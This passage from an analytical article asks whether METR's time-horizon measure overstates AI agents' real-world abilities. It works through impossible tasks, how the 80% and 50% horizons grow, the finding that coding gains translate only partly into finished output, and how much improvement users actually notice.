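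Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders cannot say how large the gap between benchmark gains and real work is at Anthropic. Naam calls the redactions in METR's report irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on transparency.

#### Are some of the tasks impossible?

The most damaging objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. METR bases its human completion times on people who succeeded, so such tasks should be rare in its task set.

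Even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones (80/85) to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the slope from METR's original data, an agent's 94% horizon is about a fifth as long as its 80% horizon. If 19% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would shrink about thirtyfold. At 20%, the agent would have to complete every possible task, and no task would be short enough for that. Impossible tasks could therefore account for nearly all of Naam's gap, although nobody has shown that they are this common.

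At 50% success the effect is much smaller. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, the horizon would shrink by a factor of less than two. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's internal horizon at 50% was 2.2 hours in October, while METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least seven times as long. After allowing for impossible tasks, a gap of about fourfold would remain. That is far smaller than 33-fold or 133-fold, but much harder to explain away.

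There is a reason to count impossible tasks as failures when the figure is used to judge whether AI can replace a researcher, because part of a researcher's job is to notice that a task is hopeless and say so. A figure used to judge whether benchmarks exaggerate AI's skills should leave those tasks out.

### A lower level or slower growth

If real-world horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark ones, they would grow at the same rate but reach each forecast level later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each and about three years at seven months each. At the faster pace, a forecast of month-long tasks in 2027 would move to 2029. If real-world horizons grew more slowly than benchmark ones, the delay would keep increasing.

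Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or the extended METR trend had predicted.

In OpenAI's figures from March to October, the calculated horizon at 80% success barely grew, which supports Naam. But the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend and somewhat slower than the recent one. The two results differ because the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and only 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. Success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer, which widens the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons.

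The slow growth of the 80% horizon depends on very small differences in success rates. If agents had succeeded at 32% rather than 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and it would have doubled about every six months instead of every 19. Oddly, a worse result on long tasks makes the horizon longer, a sign of how unreliable it is to infer an 80% horizon from tasks at which agents fail more than half the time. Data on tasks of under an hour would be much more informative.

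Four months is also too short for Naam's purpose. Even at the faster pace, the horizon would double only once in that time, and a change in the tasks researchers hand over could hide or mimic one doubling. The evidence for a lower level is therefore strong, though how much lower is uncertain, while the evidence for slower growth is weak. A year of figures, collected with the same method and a fixed mix of tasks, would test for slower growth much better.

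### From activity to finished work

Completing more tasks does not guarantee more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

A simple model shows how a gain can shrink this much. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180%. The time per release falls to

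1 − s + s/2.8

of what it was. If s is 36%, the result is 0.77, and a team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time at all, the rise would be only 56%. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, would then set the pace. The figures also have less flattering explanations, for example that some of the extra code was of little use. The flat downloads suggest that even the extra releases attracted few additional users.

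OpenAI expects the same pattern in its research. As agents take over the easiest tasks to automate, the rest will take up more of researchers' time and limit further progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

Discoveries are closer to what people want from research than lines of code or experiments are. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an effect of language models in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But a count of discoveries gives a minor software flaw the same weight as a major one, and it can rise because more people are searching.

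The NanoGPT speedrun also measures the size of each improvement. In METR's test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Progress on the index did carry over to this task, but people would still have achieved more for the same money.

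### Large on the index, small for the user

A user may notice little improvement because the earlier model could already do what they ask. The table shows the effect of doubling a model's 50% horizon from 16 to 32 hours, assuming METR's formula and its original slope hold at every task length.

| Length of the user's task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 99% |
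| 2 hours | 86% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% |
| One working month (167 hours) | 12% | 19% |

The gain is largest for tasks close to the model's horizon, and few people outside programming and research give a chatbot two days' work at a time. Someone who gives the model ten-minute tasks would hardly notice the change, which may partly explain why GPT-5 disappointed people who mainly wanted to chat. The gain would also be small for month-long projects, since the model would still fail four times out of five.

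Even there, an employer who needs 95% success before removing a human check saves nothing until the model reaches 95%. Steady progress on the index can therefore look to the employer like years without savings followed by a sudden change.

Agents can also be very useful despite a low success rate. OpenAI's researchers work with agents whose horizon at 80% success is, by Naam's estimate, about 12 minutes. Yet in an internal poll, 27 out of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power for three months to keep the agents. These are employees' opinions of their own company's product. But researchers who can check results quickly, correct an agent halfway through and run several at once have good reason to value a tool that often fails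 when left alone.
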